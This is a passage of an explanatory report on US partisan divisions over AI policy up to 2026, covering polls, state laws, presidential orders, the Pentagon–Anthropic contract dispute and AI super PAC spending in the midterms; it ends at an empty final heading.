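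### Dean Ball's forecast

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the specialists' quarrels would soon look mild. In an interview recorded in September 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin 2025, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*), he said that people who took an early interest in AI shared many values, hopes and cultural references, even when they fought over policy. Altman and Yudkowsky, for instance, might have more in common with each other than with most of the public, because both could imagine radical technological change and in some sense wanted it.

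Ball expected many more people to join the debate as they realised how much was at stake, and to be appalled by what the specialists took for granted. Their fears would mix with populism and economic interests, making the debate "much more toxic and divided". AI safety advocates had already met potential allies on the political left during the Biden administration and, in Ball's account, many ended up hating each other.

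In 2026 the specialists moved closer together, at least inside the companies. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter's website now lists 1,171 names, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Laura Weidinger of Google, who led an influential 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models, also signed.

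The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as a call to slow down, but people who disagreed about whether to slow down immediately could sign it. Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk.

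Other evidence from 2026 supports Ball's point about the distance between specialists and everyone else. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Qureshi (2026) recounts a conference conversation with someone who worried less about what would happen to humans than that humans would remain in charge. Few people in the industry seem to hold that view, but most voters would probably be alarmed that anyone does. In the podcast study, guests from the media, the arts and government were more pessimistic about AI than academics were.

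Nobody has measured whether the debate as a whole became more toxic, so that part of Ball's forecast is harder to judge. Agreement among the companies' leaders has not stopped people from questioning their motives. When Amodei proposed new laws for the most advanced AI developers in November, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei's company wanted rules to protect it from competitors. AI ethics researchers had made much the same accusation in 2023.

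## How far do voters divide by party over AI?

Most voters know little about the people quarrelling over AI. In October 2026, 83 per cent of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei and 65 per cent with Sam Altman, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Voters do have opinions about AI itself, and supporters of the two main parties want much the same from AI policy. They differ more over how fast AI is moving, how dangerous it is and whether the government has done enough. The partisan gap ranges from zero to about 24 points, depending on the question.

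### Shared goals and different worries

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many felt the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave these answers in similar numbers. They also placed similar importance on promoting innovation, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

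The parties' supporters disagreed about other goals. Democrats were more likely to want the government to limit environmental harm from AI, while Republicans were more likely to want it to help the economy grow and compete with countries such as China. Americans disagreed by party about the environment long before most had used a chatbot, so many people may be applying views they already held. That fits the theory that voters' existing ideology shapes their opinions on a new issue.

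The gap was wider on how fast AI is moving. In the same poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. A few days earlier, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans had called its risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Those earlier figures count only the most worried answer, so the other 71 per cent of Republicans did not necessarily think the risks were small.

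The gap between the parties on AI regulation depends on whether pollsters ask about the government's record or about a new rule. In June and July, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because Donald Trump was president, Democrats had a partisan reason to criticise the government's record and Republicans had one not to. The gap was about half as wide in a June poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules. In that poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported a formal review process for AI models, the Star-Telegram reports.

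| View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Source and date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points | YouGov, September |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points | Labow, September |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
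| AI models should have a formal review | 76% | 64% | 12 points | Star-Telegram, June |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| AI will be bad for the country overall | 41% | 36% | 5 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| AI will be good for medical research | 57% | 57% | 0 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March |

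Even the widest of these gaps is less than half the gap on global warming, which has been above 50 points in recent years. On most of these questions, most supporters of each party gave the same answer. A politician who wanted stricter rules for AI would therefore have many potential supporters in both parties, at least until opponents explained the rules' drawbacks.

### When China enters the question

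Opponents of a slowdown most often object that China might take the lead. In a September 2026 Politico poll, summarised by Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63 per cent of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries.

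Most Trump voters supported some regulation of AI. In May only 13 per cent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, according to Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). About three-quarters wanted strict rules or at least broad principles for companies to follow.

Two other polls also mentioned China, with quite different results. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters chose developing AI carefully to manage the risks over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was chosen as the bigger risk by 48 per cent of Republicans and 42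 per cent of Democrats, so Republicans were slightly keener on strict rules.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. Few people will say they are against being careful, and a rule that "might" help China sounds less harmful than accepting that the United States could fall behind. But Politico's September poll also came after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had rejected the idea, partly because of China. Some Republicans may have changed their minds between March and September, but polls with different questions can't show how many.

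Few Republicans or Democrats think the United States has a lead over China in AI to give up. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 17 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats thought the United States was ahead, and more people in each party thought China was.

### When did the gap open?

Asking the same question repeatedly gives better evidence of change. When Pew began asking whether AI made people more concerned than excited, Republicans were the more worried party, by about 15 points according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Figures from Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, show how the two parties came level:

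| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |

This is the example of the 200 voters in reverse. The total hardly moved, but a 13-point gap almost disappeared because Republicans became less worried and Democrats became more worried. In June 2026 the total was back at 52 per cent (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

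Democrats now trust the government to regulate AI less than Republicans do, a reversal since 2024. That year, when Joe Biden was president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Much of this must be a reaction to who was president. A similar divide had appeared by March 2025, two months after Trump took office, when Anderson and Bishop found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. In the same survey, 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do it.

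Opinions of AI companies are more revealing, because the election did not change who ran them. In 2024 about 60 per cent of each party's supporters had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the share had fallen to 53 per cent among Republicans and risen to 65 per cent among Democrats. Axios describes the same trend in companies' reputations. Republicans and Democrats differed more than before in their views of OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and X, and 44 per cent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats.

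The gap over the pace of development seems to be newer. At the start of June 2026, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). Less than four months later, the AP-NORC poll showed a gap of 22 points, up from 5. The two organisations recruit respondents differently and their questions were not identical, so the true change could be smaller. If the change was real, most of it came from Republicans, as one would expect if they were following Trump, who spent part of September attacking people who warned of disaster.

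The party gap over the government's record on regulation did not widen in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys put it at 24 points in February and March and 22 points in June and July, a difference well within the margin of error. No single date marks when AI became a party issue for voters, because the parties had split over trust by early 2025 and over the government's record by early 2026, and may have split over the pace of development that summer.

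Some of these opinions are also unstable. Navigator Research reported that 55 per cent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI in December 2025, 47 per cent in September 2026 and 54 per cent in the first days of October. The recovery followed Trump's meeting with technology executives in Washington, which may have reassured some Republicans. But Republicans were only part of each sample, so some of the change could be due to chance.

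### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. Within about a month in autumn 2026, pollsters reported a Republican lead, a Democratic lead and a near tie.

| Poll (2026) | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Chose neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, mid-September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, late September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
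| Navigator, early October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Rothschild (2026) points out in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that the Republican lead in the first poll was within the margin of error. Republicans still did better on AI than on the economy, immigration and other subjects in the same survey, where Democrats led by 7 to 10 points.

Far more people chose a party when it was harder to avoid choosing. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 82 per cent of voters picked one. In the AP-NORC poll, which let people say that they trusted neither or both equally, only 44 per cent did, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Many people with a weak preference probably name a party when a pollster presses them and decline when they have another option. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party would handle AI better, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

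Ratings of the president show the same effect. Approval of Trump's handling of AI was almost identical in the AP-NORC and Navigator polls, at 31 and 33 per cent. But disapproval was 67 per cent in the AP-NORC poll and 52 per cent in the Navigator poll, where more people gave no opinion.

Navigator Research also asked people to compare Democrats with "Trump and Republicans". Including Trump's name may have reduced support for Republicans, since most people disapproved of how he was handling AI. In an earlier Navigator poll, 25 per cent trusted Republicans more and 23 per cent trusted Democrats more.

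Navigator is a progressive project, but that can't fully explain the Democratic lead it found, because Rasmussen Reports, whose results are often better for Republicans than other pollsters', found one too. Rasmussen's *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* called the lead a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters surveyed in mid-September. The New York Times also surveyed voters that month, so the wording of the questions or the people reached must account for much of the disagreement.

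Voters are much less sure which party would do better on AI than on older issues. In YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues*, 33 per cent didn't know and 30 per cent saw no difference between the parties. On the environment, those figures were 17 and 19 per cent, and Democrats led by 18 points. Either party could still become the one voters trust on AI, so leaders in both have a reason to keep raising it.

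### Age and occupation

Young Americans have become much more negative about AI. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026, according to McClain and Park. Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27 per cent two years earlier. Because young voters lean towards the Democrats, some of the apparent party divide may be a generational one.

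The Annenberg survey suggests that age matters more than party for what people expect from AI, while party matters more for what they think of the government. Adults under 30 were 17 points more likely than those aged 65 or over to expect AI to be bad for the country. Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect this. On whether the government had done too little, the gap was 4 points between the age groups and 22 points between the parties. The survey included only 213 people under 30, so the age figures are approximate.

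Differences in education and occupation seem to explain why Democrats use AI more at work than Republicans. In early 2026, 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans in a large Gallup panel of American workers used AI frequently at work, according to *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026). There was no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans with the same level of education. Among those who also worked in the same occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more.

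Democrats use AI more than Republicans because they more often have degrees and office jobs in which AI is useful. Democrats and Republicans who do the same job use it about equally. For COVID-19 vaccination, by contrast, party was a better predictor than education of who got vaccinated.

Fear of losing a job to AI did not fit this pattern. Bloom and Makridis found no clear difference between the parties through 2025, but by early 2026 they found a gap of 4.2 points that education and occupation could not explain. In the Annenberg survey from the same months, 35 per cent of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. That gap is wider partly because it isn't adjusted for occupation. Democrats and Republicans in similar jobs may therefore be starting to disagree about who will gain and lose from AI.

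### Votes against data centres

Data centres have brought the parties' voters closer together than any other AI policy issue that has reached a ballot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans between February–March and June–July 2026, which narrowed the partisan gap slightly, from 18 to 15 points. Most participants answered both surveys, and the change was about as large among them, so a different mix of participants didn't cause it.

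Voters acted on these opinions on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures on data centers in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). North Dakota is a strongly Republican state, but one small city is weak evidence about Republicans elsewhere. Ballots are secret, so local results can't show how each party's supporters voted. Such measures also tend to appear where residents are already angry about a project, so they are a poor sample of the country.

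People can vote against a data centre without having any view on AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that when Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, 50 per cent mentioned local resources and 20 per cent the effect on their living costs. Only 14 per cent expressed a generally negative view of AI. Gallup also found that 53 per cent of people opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and far more opposed a data centre.

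A Republican who votes to keep a data centre out of town may still agree with Trump about competing with China. The votes are good evidence that party loyalty does not outweigh a local burden that people expect to bear themselves, but weaker evidence that the same coalition would support national rules on how companies train and test AI.

### Is the divide an American one?

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about it. The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but widespread concern does not necessarily mean that voters are divided by party.

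*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on political differences. It reports a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. People who placed themselves on the left and those who placed themselves on the right did not clearly differ in their choices, or in whether they thought AI needed regulation at all.

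Those results on ideology combine all seven countries, so a divide in one of them could disappear in the average. American opinion on international rules shows how this can happen. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 51 per cent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act alone. But about 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, while about 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting alone.

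In Germany, politics seems to have mattered as early as June 2023. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed interviews with 1,506 people from that month and found that support for legal limits on AI depended strongly on political alignment, as well as on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The study classified people by the party they intended to vote for, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about left and right, and the two can differ. The German study also grouped parties into left, right and other, which makes comparison with the United States easier but could hide disagreement between parties on the same side, such as the Greens and the Social Democrats.

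## Why did lawmakers first agree on AI and then divide?

Lawmakers once agreed about AI at least as much as voters do now. In December 2021 Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff sent a survey to 7,355 American state legislators. *How new issues become polarized* reports that 65 per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans.

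Only 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered the AI survey, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Legislators who responded were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample also included only about 43 Democrats, so the survey could have missed a fairly large partisan gap. Because of these limits, the researchers also used votes, speeches and testimony for four case studies of AI rules that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

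### Four triggers of party conflict

Jacobson and her colleagues identified four things that can divide the parties over a new subject. One is how a bill's supporters define the problem. They might object to hiring software because applicants can't find out how it works, or because it rejects too many black applicants. Lawmakers in both parties tend to dislike secrecy, but they have argued about racial discrimination for decades and already hold opposing positions.

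The parties also divide over how the government should act. In the survey, 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans preferred formal regulation. Most other Republicans wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives, and 8 per cent would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to want more AI expertise in government. But the parties gave similar support to making companies assess the risks of certain AI products.

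Lawmakers also notice which companies, campaigners, experts and other stakeholders take part in a debate. Republicans gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, but on specific questions about ethics or national security, both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics.

The gap between the parties also depends on the policy area. In the survey, 51 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. The gap was even wider for autonomous weapons, but for self-driving cars the figures were 28 and 31 per cent.

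### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. In committee, one representative denied that it was biased, and a spokesman for defence lawyers argued that the real injustice was the existing bail system, which favours people with money. The bill narrowly survived. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement but kept one on transparency, which prevented companies from using trade secrets to hide how their software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed this version unanimously.

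Chaney had help from companies that insure bail. They make money when judges require bail, and the software could lead judges to release more people without it. Their trade association helped draft the bill, so Republicans could vote for an AI rule and protect an established business at the same time. The American Civil Liberties Union, usually an ally of Democrats, told the committee about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That example interested legislators who had opposed the bill.

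The same year, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. The law met almost no resistance. In 2021 lawmakers proposed that employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview should also report applicants' race and ethnicity. One Republican supporter described this as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against the proposal even though the state could not penalise employers who failed to comply.

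Colorado's legislature voted on AI bills in 2021 and 2022. The first made insurance companies test their pricing systems for discrimination. Ten insurance associations opposed it or demanded large changes, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The second bill paused purchases of facial-recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics supported it, the police chiefs' association encouraged a pause, and only two witnesses testified against it. Some of the Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

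| Law | Main problem discussed | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Secrecy, after supporters dropped bias | Public access to information about court software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy and secrecy | Notice and consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance | Tests and reports by insurers | Party line |
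| Colorado, 2022 | Several, including discrimination | A pause in government purchases | Republicans divided |

Strict rules did not always divide the parties. Colorado's facial-recognition law was stricter than its insurance law but won more Republican votes. Mentions of race can't fully explain the divide either, because discrimination came up in both Colorado debates. Republicans may have cared more about whether a law restricted private businesses or the government. The study covers only five votes, on bills that differed in many ways, so it can't show which trigger mattered most.

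### Subsystem shopping

Jacobson and her colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for placing a new issue in whichever policy area offers the least resistance. AI could fit into many policy areas because it has so many uses. In Idaho, supporters presented the bill as a rule about government technology instead of a change to criminal justice. In Colorado, supporters covered schools and police in the same bill, so a vote for it looked less like a vote against the police.

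This kind of agreement can be shallow. Democrats may have accepted the first Illinois law because they hoped to strengthen it later, and Republicans because they thought it might prevent stricter rules. Representative Mary Flowers, a Democrat, argued that only notifying applicants would do little about discrimination and might help employers justify using the software. Lawmakers with such different aims could agree until someone proposed the next step, which happened two years later in Illinois.

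The study covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out party fights that killed a bill. Its evidence also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In Colorado that year, the main company fighting the facial-recognition bill had little lobbying experience. AI developers have since become some of the best-funded lobbyists in American politics. The study is therefore better evidence of how lawmakers cooperated while AI was obscure than of why they stopped.

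### From Biden's order to Trump's

Members of Congress continued to cooperate on narrow subjects after ChatGPT appeared. Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored bills on deceptive election material, labels for AI-generated content and access to research computers. In 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake images made with AI. Its sponsors had targeted a use of AI that neither party defends.

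Presidents divided the parties more over general rules for AI. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order also directed agencies to protect workers and prevent discrimination by algorithms, so it combined the risk of disaster with subjects on which the parties already disagreed. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order and complained that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

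Three days later, Trump signed an order calling for AI systems free from "ideological bias". Some Idaho Republicans had denied in 2019 that software was biased against racial minorities, but now a Republican president was complaining of bias against conservatives.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Trump administration renamed but kept the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models. This resembles Frances Lee's finding that presidents can divide the parties even on subjects with little ideological content. But Biden and Trump did not create the whole disagreement. Republican state legislators were already less keen than Democrats on formal regulation in 2021, before either president made AI a priority.

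### Who should write the rules?

Republicans were less willing to follow Trump on preemption, the use of federal rules to override or block state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Technology companies wanted a single set of national rules. But Republican-led states, including Utah, had passed their own AI laws, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

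Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it after his compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed and he was certain to lose. A senator could also oppose this ban and still want national rules. But tactics that night don't fully explain the resistance, because bipartisan opposition also defeated a second attempt to limit state laws later that year, NOTUS reports.

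Republicans could oppose the ban on state AI regulation without sounding like Democrats, because many conservatives believe that states should make their own laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, argued that states must keep the right to regulate AI "and anything else" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, also opposed the ban, but he blamed the AI industry's control over the White House.

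In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold federal funds from them, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Sanders and Schneier's claim that the order "neutered" the states is too strong, because a president can't cancel a state law by order and states can defend their laws in court. Their argument that the order strained Trump's coalition by favouring technology companies over his populist supporters is more persuasive.

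### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration also fell out with Anthropic, a company that wanted more regulation. In June 2024, while Biden was president, Anthropic agreed to let the Defense Department use its AI model, Claude, for classified work. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. Trump's officials expanded the contract in July 2025. Dean Ball, who was working in the White House at the time, told Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that they had kept almost the same restrictions.

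That autumn Emil Michael, a senior official at what was now called the Department of War, decided the restrictions were too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. Anthropic conceded some points but not those two. The department then cancelled the contract and designated Claude a supply chain risk, which barred the department's contractors from using the model in at least some of their work. Mounk pointed out that the government usually reserves this label for companies such as Huawei, which he described as effectively controlled by the Chinese state.

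Officials under both presidents had accepted the restrictions, so this dispute didn't begin as a disagreement between the parties. Even Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI policy, condemned the department's response. Republican voters didn't clearly turn against the company either.

### The accord and the November plan

By September 2026 the White House was also asking companies for safety measures. Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Biden had obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from seven companies in 2023. Both presidents used voluntary commitments, the kind of light intervention that Republican state legislators had been willing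 to accept.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan goes much further than the accord. It would make risk assessments compulsory and let the government block dangerous training of AI models. Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed it as self-serving. Formal regulation of this kind had also divided state legislators by party in 2021, so support for the accord doesn't mean Republicans in Congress would vote for Amodei's plan.

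### Divisions inside each party

Some of the most public arguments about AI have been between members of the same party. Among Republicans, Sacks and other technology investors want few restrictions so that American companies can stay ahead of China. Steve Bannon, who calls such people "broligarchs", complained that opening a nail salon in Washington is more regulated than AI, according to NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has questioned why taxpayers should subsidise a technology that could eliminate office jobs. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners.

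Vance, a former venture capitalist who grew up in a working-class town in Ohio, has ties to both groups. He argues that technology helps American manual workers and that immigrants replace them. This argument lets him defend AI and still promise to protect workers. The European research on robots and the radical right suggests that it could win votes.

Democrats disagree about how to balance investment against the harm AI might do. When Amazon announced a $20 billion AI investment in Pennsylvania in June 2025, Governor Josh Shapiro said the state was "all in on AI". Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan also welcomed AI investment and data centres. Gavin Newsom of California has signed some AI rules and vetoed others. On the party's left, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned that an AI investment bubble could threaten the economy, and allies of Bernie Sanders expect workers to see AI as a threat. Environmental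 campaigners object to the electricity and water that data centres use. Unions have mixed interests, since data centres provide work for builders while AI threatens the jobs of writers and office staff.

A Democratic strategist told NBC News that party leaders were considering either attacking the industry outright or trying to keep it out of elections in return for modest rules. Money affects that choice because Democrats who want to run for president in 2028 may need donations from technology executives.

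Lawmakers have divided by party most clearly over data centres. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) for *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The overall scores were mixed within both parties, which suggests a less complete division than NOTUS found. Both results depend on how journalists interpreted lawmakers' statements and votes. Republican lawmakers seem to disagree with their own voters on data centres, since most Republicans oppose having one nearby.

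### Do people who fear catastrophe belong on the right?

Ball told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "AI doomers", people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, fit in better on the political right than on the left. He said this was because progressives who work on AI ethics hate technology companies too much to believe the companies are about to build AI that powerful.

The hostility between AI ethics and AI safety researchers in 2023 supports his description of one part of the left. Some well-known Republicans have also taken the fear of catastrophe seriously. Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government test advanced models for dangers including loss of human control.

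Much of the other evidence, however, links AI safety more closely to Democrats. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote the main AI safety laws in California and New York, are both Democrats. Democratic voters are also more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. On the right, Bannon's populists and religious conservatives often worry about jobs, children and the power of technology companies, concerns that only partly overlap with the fear of extinction.

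Few of these facts test Ball's claim directly. The question about serious risks was not specifically about catastrophe, and some Democrats may have answered it with Trump's policies in mind. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear difference between left and right over putting safety first. Ball may be right that some conservative ideas, such as suspicion of rapid social change, suit people who fear advanced AI. But in American elections and legislatures, those people have found at least as much support among Democrats as among Republicans.

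### Two networks of donors

AI donors tried to gain influence in both parties at once. Most of their money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light national regulation that would override state laws. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

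A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Leading the Future copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish critics.

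Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores was far from the favourite when the network announced its campaign against him in November 2025, and Weigel thought the attention had helped him. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. Sledge puts their combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

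Bores lost in June 2026. In a concession speech quoted by WYSU (2026), he said the industry had learned "just how ready people are to push back". Leading the Future had defeated a critic, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. An industry representative told Fortune (2026) that no earlier contest had set the two camps against each other. The most expensive fight over AI policy was therefore between Democrats.

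### Did the money follow party lines?

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on races for 68 seats. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculates that $50.2 million of this was spent to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. The Bores race explains most or all of the gap, because White appears to count spending on both sides of a Democratic primary as helping Democrats. Without the $21.3 million that Sledge found in that race, the Democratic total falls to $28.9 million, almost the same as the Republican one.

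Despite that near-equality, the camps differed. Rouhandeh reported in October that groups promoting AI had spent more on Republicans, while sceptical groups had aimed almost all their attacks at Republicans.

| Spending | Helped Democrats | Helped Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs (White) | $50.2 million | $28.8 million |
| The same, without the Bores race | about $29 million | $28.8 million |
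| Pro-AI groups (Rouhandeh) | $11 million | $18.5 million |
| Attacks by AI-sceptic groups (Rouhandeh) | $9 million | under $1 million |

Rouhandeh's figures seem to leave out the Bores race, because they list only two candidates who received more than $1 million in support from sceptics, and neither is Bores. The figures may therefore better reflect spending on candidates still running in October. In those races, money partly followed party lines. The sceptics' main target was Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, although he had a mixed record on data centres and had proposed protecting households from the cost of supplying the centres with electricity.

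There were still many exceptions. Public First's network spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary and $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman in Colorado. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $700,000 on a candidate in a Massachusetts primary. Leading the Future's early successes included two Republican primaries in Texas, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

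### What the 2026 elections changed

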